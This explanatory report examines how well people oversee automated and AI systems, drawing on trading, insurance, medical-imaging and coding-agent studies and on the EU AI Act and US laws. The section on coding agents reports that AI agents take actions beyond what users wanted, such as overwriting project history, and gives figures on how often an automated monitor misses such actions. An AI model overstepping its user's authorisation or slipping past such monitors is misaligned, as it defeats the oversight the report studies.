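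The staff had warnings before any of this happened. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and the error, "Power Peg disabled" (Power Peg was the old function). But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one of Knight's accounts when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it automatically. The screen they were watching didn't show the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers as well.

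Knight's staff had 45 minutes, about a thousand times as long as an average driver takes to regain control of a car. That was enough time to disconnect the router, but not to understand the system while it was still running. According to the SEC, staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and Knight had given them none. A person who believes they must find the cause before intervening may act far too late, even if they notice the problem at once.

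### When there are too many decisions to review

Suppose an AI agent takes 20,000 actions in a day, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take about 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts without breaks. One reviewer working a single shift would have 1.44 seconds for each action. She could check a random 5% in slightly more than one shift, but she would then see only about one in twenty of the harmful actions.

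In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. PxDx compares each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna considers it acceptable, and flags claims that don't match. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors rejected over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 rejections took ten seconds.

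Reviewing 300,000 claims takes doctors 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, and would take 2,500 hours at 30 seconds each. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. He said that before PxDx, paying many small claims had been cheaper than reviewing them. Cigna could have kept careful human review by continuing to pay those claims or by spending more on doctors. Deployers that complain of having too many decisions to review have often set that number themselves by choosing how many to automate.

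Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, that its doctors don't reject claims without examining them, and that it reviews claims after patients have received the care. In another ProPublica article, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), former Cigna doctor Debby Day said that she had caught errors in patients' files, including the wrong body part and the wrong disease, and that her managers had told her to work faster or risk losing her job.

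Policyholders sued Cigna in California in 2023. The judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. He let some of the plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties as a manager of their health plans and had competed unfairly. In its later reply to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments" but denied that PxDx is an algorithm. Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to treat the case as a class action on behalf of everyone affected. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

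A second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth uses to estimate how long elderly patients will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to cut off payment for care. UnitedHealth denies this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators can approve care, but only doctors, of whom there are about 122, can refuse it, and these doctors do not rely on nH Predict.

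The allegations against UnitedHealth concern pressure to agree with the machine more than a shortage of time. The complaint alleged that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the tool's projections, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The health news site STAT had reported that managers set employees a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected length, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. If the allegations are true, giving employees more time per patient would have changed little.

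In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, leaving two based on contract. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* describes a March 2026 order requiring the company to produce more documents. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action status and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. No court has decided whether the allegations against either insurer are true.

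The surviving part of the UnitedHealth case depends on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) notes that the judge in that case also relied on the insurer's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. Neither lawsuit is about negligence, which would require a court to decide how many seconds a careful review should take. It is easier for a judge to decide whether a company broke a promise of human review.

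### How people supervise AI agents

AI agents that write software can ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are presumably matters of taste, but people seem to review a few large questions more carefully than hundreds of small ones.

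Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being studied but not why. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

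Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it work without interruption. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people may be more careful with their own projects. But the low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as they went on, since the stakes were just as low at the beginning.

People change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026, summarised by Blockchain News) reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of their sessions, rising to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from being in the loop, approving each step, to being on the loop, intervening when something looks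 wrong.

The interruption figures don't show whether these users stepped in at the right moments. Anthropic also cautions that part of the shift may reflect the product's settings, because all users started with manual approval at the time and some changed the setting once they knew how. Since August 2026, the company has been making an automated check the default, so many users no longer see most approval requests.

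### Deciding in advance when to stop

If nobody can act in time during an emergency, the people who build or deploy the system can decide beforehand when it must stop. Knight's $2 million limit could have worked this way. The firm's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic cut-off at that limit would have stopped the router almost immediately. An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits. Someone at Knight would still have had to choose the limit, and one set too low would have repeatedly halted ordinary trading.

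Deployers can also slow a system down. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 960 in a shift, so limiting the agent to that number per shift would let her check everything it does, but it would also prevent the agent from doing 95% of its work. A looser limit would still restrict how much damage the agent could do before anyone looked, and whoever sets the limit must decide how much damage is acceptable.

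Delaying only the irreversible steps takes much less time. If 40 of the agent's 20,000 actions are irreversible, such as making a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, a reviewer could spend five minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. Someone must first list those actions correctly, and the reviewer must also check the information behind each one. In the example of the hospital agent that misread a patient's weight, a delay would hold up the drug order, but the reviewer would catch the mistake only if she checked the weight as well as the dose. Delay does not help when waiting is itself the danger, as it was for the man in the emergency queue.

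Automated monitors can keep up with an agent where people can't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the current default monitor. A fast first stage checks each potentially risky action, and a slower second stage re-examines any that the first flags. Anthropic's engineers tested the monitor on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real ones that went beyond what the user wanted.

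| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Wrongly blocked, per 20,000 ordinary actions | 1,700 | 80 |

Adding the second stage removes most of the needless interruptions but lets more than twice as many overreaching actions through. If a person had to spend 30 seconds on each wrongly blocked action, the first stage alone would create about 14 hours of work, compared with 40 minutes for both stages together. Anthropic's engineers chose to use both stages. In doing so, they settled the trade-off between missed harm and needless intervention, which the nurse makes for each patient, once and in advance for every user.

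In most of the misses the engineers examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The engineers recommend that people still carefully review changes to important systems themselves.

The monitor returns control to the user after it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. By then the user may have been doing something else for hours, like the distracted driver. But the agent can wait while the user reads what it has done, an advantage the driver doesn't have.

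A person who designs a stopping rule usually has the time that a supervisor lacks. The designer can ask colleagues, test the rule on old cases and write down their reasons. Their choices are also easier to judge afterwards. Nobody could fairly blame Knight's staff for missing one bad order among millions, but the SEC could point out that Knight had no cut-off and no second technician to check the installation.

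Designers can only write rules for failures they have thought of, though, and they tend to think of the most recent one. In October 2011 a different part of Knight had mistakenly traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems, including the router, could also send bad orders.

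## How well do people notice an AI's mistakes?

People miss many of an AI's mistakes even when they have time to look for them. Radiologists, programmers and office workers in recent experiments caught between about a fifth and just over half of the errors in front of them. Three different problems could make the nurse in the emergency department miss the danger to the man with the head injury:

- Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. She reads in his notes that he has vomited, but assumes the system allowed for it.
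- Fading attention. After hours of watching a queue that rarely needs her, she no longer reads the notes closely.
- Loss of skill. After years of letting the system decide, she reads the note and doesn't recognise vomiting after a blow to the head as a warning sign.

These problems need different remedies. A break may restore a nurse's attention but won't restore a lost skill, and an alert, skilled nurse may still defer to the machine.

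### Automation bias

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was an AI's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

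| Radiologists | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done without the AI, and the correct suggestions may account for some of the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages directly to hospitals, partly because the AI was simulated. A real product that was wrong about 30% of scans would also be unlikely to stay in clinical use for long.

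A wrong suggestion from an AI can affect where people look as well as what they conclude. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study that tracked the eye movements of people reading mammograms. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%. They also spent less time looking, so some of them may never have seen the evidence that the AI was wrong.

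False alarms mislead people too, though perhaps not experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers called the scan clear in 7 of 30 readings with the AI, compared with 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers called the scan clear in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

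Warning people that an AI system is unreliable may not stop them from following its mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even though they knew the system was unreliable.

People can also have the opposite problem and reject good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. They earned more if the applicant they picked had done well at adding up numbers or had paid back more money. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI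 that ignored gender and nationality, or from a discriminatory one that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They often overrode the AI they were given, though most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. The advice still influenced them. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

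The experimenters had told these professionals that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, so they had not simply overlooked its bias. In interviews afterwards, they put their employer's interests ahead of their own views on fairness and asked for more guidance on when to override the AI. A reviewer who notices a problem may still do nothing if she doesn't know that correcting it is her job.

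### Fading attention

Part of the control problem is that people struggle to stay alert while supervising a reliable machine. Colonoscopy provides evidence of this from real work. A doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious patches on the screen. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* covers 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital. With the AI, doctors found an adenoma in 49.9% of their first three examinations of the day, but in 39.9% of later ones. Without it, the figures were 39.4% and 40.9%.

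The AI's benefit therefore disappeared later in the day, although the doctors' unaided performance did not decline. The researchers were looking for alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to repeated prompts, and the results fit that explanation. Differences between earlier and later patients are a less likely explanation, because they would probably have affected the examinations without AI too.

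Anthropic's paid testers showed a similar decline over a session of approving a coding agent's commands. Both groups were busy, the doctors with steering a camera and the testers with answering questions, so being busy doesn't necessarily keep a reviewer's attention on the AI's errors.

### Loss of skill

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after.

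Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, notes that the two groups of patients differed, and that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. That difference could be due to chance, though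 the margin of error also allows for a real drop of about five points. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors. Those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving at examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

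The evidence for loss of skill is therefore weaker than the evidence for automation bias, at least over a few years and among doctors who were already trained. A trainee who has always worked with an AI might never acquire the skill, and these studies can't rule that out.

### Checking the work of AI agents

The radiologists had one image and one suggestion to consider, but someone reviewing a long piece of work by an AI agent has to figure out where the mistake might be.

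Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden fault but passed the automatic tests. The experimenters had warned everyone that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

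In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more checking than the required tests, but often the wrong kind. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges, and it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants tried a check relevant to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of these it produced evidence of the fault. In five of those 35 cases, they didn't realise what the evidence meant.

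The seven participants who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and the six who called themselves beginners fixed 17%, though these groups were small. Experience of using AI agents made no clear difference. Participants were not rushed, but they spent an average of only 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the fault, compared with 10.8 minutes on those where they fixed it.

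In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed.

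In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can hide a mistake in carrying it out, as with the hospital agent that misread a patient's weight.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 61% said they need more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code. People's behaviour shows less sign of this caution. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, cited in the same paper, 385 developers decided whether to accept changes to code. Labelling a change as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more wrong changes when the code was more complex. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) likewise found that disclosing the use of AI did not bias reviewers' ratings.

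Records of real projects also suggest that people don't give AI-written code extra scrutiny. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 61% received no review. In projects where both agents and people proposed changes, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's. About a quarter of the human comments on the agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% of those on people's changes.

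### What will change as AI improves

Some of these figures describe people, and others describe a particular AI. The aquarium errors came from an agent that newer ones have probably surpassed. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the faults in their study, so their 39% measures how well people catch faults, not how often agents make them. That figure also depends on which faults they chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

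Automation bias should persist as models change, because it appeared with both simulated and real AI, and in people who do very different jobs. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that the bias may be stronger with models that write fluent, confident text, but found no direct tests of this. Laboratory conditions also differ from those at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and some of Dissanayake's participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher.

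As AI improves, people may get worse at catching its errors, but the overall result may still be safer because the AI makes fewer of them.

### When people improve the results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The comparison with people alone is useful to a hospital deciding whether to give its nurses an AI. A hospital that already has an AI that outperforms its nurses would need to compare the pair with the AI alone to learn whether the nurses' checks improve the results.

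The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that one group of researchers tested using the same experimental design.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
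|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This fits the break-even calculation for overriding an AI, in which a reviewer's usefulness depends on how her errors compare with the AI's. The relationship may well hold for newer models, but people now outperform AI at fewer tasks than they did in 2023.

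AI can help people even in skilled work such as colonoscopy. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports similar benefits in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. But *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* describes a trial in which doctors already found adenomas in 53.9% of examinations without AI, and the software made no significant difference.

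In both the bird and colonoscopy tasks, people could look at the thing itself and knew enough to judge it. Checking the colonoscopy software's output is also very quick, since it marks a spot and the doctor looks there. If it misses an adenoma, the doctor can still find it, provided she keeps searching. The people judging hotel reviews had only the text, and were little better than chance at spotting a fake. The nurse is in a similar position if all she has is the man's place in the queue, but more like the people identifying birds if she examines him.

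### Helping reviewers catch more errors

Explanations and confidence scores are popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference across the 106 experiments of Vaccaro and colleagues. Dratsch suggested a similar remedy, showing the probability of each output, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a more ambitious aid, a display that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence. Judging by the results of their third study, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the new display, the same number as with the old one. They found errors faster, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 before. The green ticks beside each requirement may have contributed to this confidence, because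 some of them were wrong.

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that found such methods can reduce overreliance on AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their ratings. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, while others trusted the AI more than themselves.

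Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's therefore doesn't prevent people from deferring to the AI, but it shows when they changed their minds. It also takes time, because a nurse would have to assess every patient, and a programmer might have to write much of the code meant for the agent.

Showing people their own failures looks more promising. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in their first three tasks. They were then told which of their solutions had failed, and afterwards they fixed 51%. Their confidence hardly changed and they didn't check more often, but they chose better checks and understood the results better. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about "made me think there might be a trap". The study had no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

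Directing reviewers' attention to the most important concerns may also help. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, and respondents rated this among the most useful strategies. Those who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up.

A deployer could try to keep reviewers suspicious by planting known errors among the AI's outputs and telling reviewers which ones they missed. The evidence for this is indirect and not very encouraging. Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task where the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, but if alertness does fade that quickly, an occasional planted error won't sustain it. Planted errors would still let a deployer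 measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, which approval rates don't show. A hospital would also have to make sure that no planted error ever reached a patient.

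## What do laws requiring human oversight demand, and can people do it?

Laws that require human oversight place most duties on organisations and few on the people who supervise the systems. Developers must build systems that people can supervise, and deployers must choose suitable supervisors and support them. Supervisors with enough time, information and authority can do much of the oversight these laws require, but the laws cannot keep them alert when they are tired.

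The best-known example is the EU's AI Act, whose oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. Some are used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Others belong to products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I). Annex III also lists systems for sorting emergency patients, so the software that put the man with the head injury near the bottom of the queue would be high-risk in the EU.

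### What developers must make possible

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer can build safeguards into the system or specify ones for the deployer to set up. Either way, the reviewer must be able to do five things, which the table applies to the nurse in the emergency department.

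| The reviewer must be able to | What the developer might provide | What the nurse would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Test results showing which injuries it ranks badly | Remember those weaknesses while watching the queue |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that shows a patient's notes before the system's ranking | Question a placement that looks routine |
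| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The main reasons for each placement | Notice that the reasons leave out the vomiting |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override its output | A control that moves a patient up | Decide when to use it |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button and a backup list | Recognise that the whole system is failing |

The developer's duty ends with the middle column. Article 14 does not require the nurse to do what is in the last column. Clause (d) also gives her no guidance on when to override, so she has to weigh the risks herself.

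A stop button is probably the easiest of these safeguards to build, but it gives her little control because she could halt the queue but not correct it. Chiodo and colleagues would call this trivial monitoring. Halting isn't necessarily safe either, because if the software stops with 40 people waiting, someone still has to decide who sees the doctor next.

Clause (b) requires only that the reviewer can stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since clinicians reading chest X-rays followed bad advice from a system they knew to be unreliable.

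The developer has to provide all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can argue about how much a particular system needs. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could easily get someone detained.

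### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people, it must suspend use and tell the developer or distributor, as well as the regulator. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

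A hospital that gave one untrained nurse 80 patients to watch could therefore break the law even if nobody was harmed, whereas a negligence claim requires an injured person.

However, Article 26 doesn't set a maximum number of patients or a minimum time for each decision. It leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. The privacy professionals' association IAPP warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies the staffing rule. A chart may show that the nurse has authority over the queue, but not that she has the training or time to use it.

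### Who deals with automation bias?

Article 14 puts the explicit duty about automation bias on developers, but deployers control many of the causes of that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a developer can change the screen and the instructions, while the deployer sets reviewers' workload and working conditions. They argue that courts could read Article 26's requirement that reviewers have the "necessary" training and support as covering automation bias too.

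Laux and Ruschemeier also expect some developers to add a warning notice and do nothing else. They think this would break the law, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a developer who never tests whether the warning works can't know if the oversight is effective. On their reading, evidence that reviewers still defer to the machine could count against the developer.

Such evidence would be hard to get. If the nurse missed the danger to one patient, she might have trusted the software too much, or she might have made an ordinary mistake. Psychologists usually need many decisions to show a bias, and repeating the nurse's shift as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think regulators will have to rely on experts who examine working conditions and records, such as the time stamp on each decision. Such an expert would look for figures like Cigna's average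 of 1.2 seconds per rejected claim.

Sometimes people also disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of recruitment software whose developer promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the developer's test. The employer may still consider the result fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use neither standard.

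Article 14 mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust AI too little. A developer could therefore try to comply by making reviewers more suspicious of every AI output, which can add more errors than it removes when the AI is accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer technical standards that refer to current research on how people work with AI, including both tendencies.

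### When the rules start

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, at least to the systems in Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I.

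Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. If a developer has sold even one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A private hospital could therefore buy an unchanged older triage system in 2029 that was not designed to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

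The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of either article, but they may narrow Article 14's reach. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where it can limit the article for AI in regulated products, provided that other safety law protects people at least as well. The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff about AI. Organisations must now support their staff's learning, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

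### When a human's part is real

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company can avoid the restriction by putting a human in charge of the decision, so courts have to determine whether that human really decides.

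In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored how likely someone was to repay a loan, and a lender then refused that person credit. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily.

Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this can be true even when the lender's employee has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could meet all the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. Similarly, if emergency patients almost always saw the doctor in the order the software chose, a court might treat the software's ranking as the decision, even though a nurse was at the screen.

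The SCHUFA test depends on how much the software influences the outcome, not on how carefully a person checks it. A loan officer might study every file and still agree with an accurate score nearly every time. Overriding the score more often could make the officer's role look more genuine, but it would lead to worse decisions if the score is better than the officer's own judgement.

### Colorado and California

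Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before that duty took effect. The new law drops the duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The replacement will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

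The new law instead lets people ask for a human review when software has materially influenced an important decision against them, for example about a job, a loan or health care. The deployer has to provide this only as far as is commercially reasonable. Holland & Knight (2026) list what makes such a review "meaningful":

- The reviewer has authority to approve, change or override the decision.
- They have training for the review.
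- They consider the primary evidence.
- They have information about the system's inputs, limitations and main factors.
- They do not default to the system's output.

The last item is about how the reviewer behaves, which Article 14 doesn't address. It would be hard to prove, for the same reasons as automation bias. The requirement to consider primary evidence is easier to check and probably more useful, because someone who reads the loan application has a basis for disagreeing with the score. But the review happens after the decision, which may be soon enough for a person refused a loan but wouldn't have helped the man in the emergency queue.

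California's bill SB 833 would have required a human monitor to approve any plan or action proposed by an AI system before it took effect in critical infrastructure run by state agencies (GovBuddy, *SB 833*). The state Senate passed the bill, but a committee held it back on 13 August 2026, and it has not become law (CalMatters, *SB 833*). Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, also proposed human oversight of AI in electricity and gas networks (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). The Senate moved this second bill to its inactive file in May at his request (LegiScan, 2026, *CA SB1011*).

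SB 833 would have guaranteed a person the chance to stop each action, but not the time to think about it. Checking every action of a busy AI agent would take a large team of monitors. If a monitor could satisfy the law by approving a whole plan, the work would be far more manageable, and monitors might review the plan more carefully than they would individual actions, as Claude Code's users seem to do.

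### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that they could do harm. He argued that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it anyway reassures the public about software that governments perhaps shouldn't use at all. He also argued that it shifts responsibility from the agency and the software's maker to the employee who uses the software. Green proposed that agencies be required to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that there is evidence the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in approving it.

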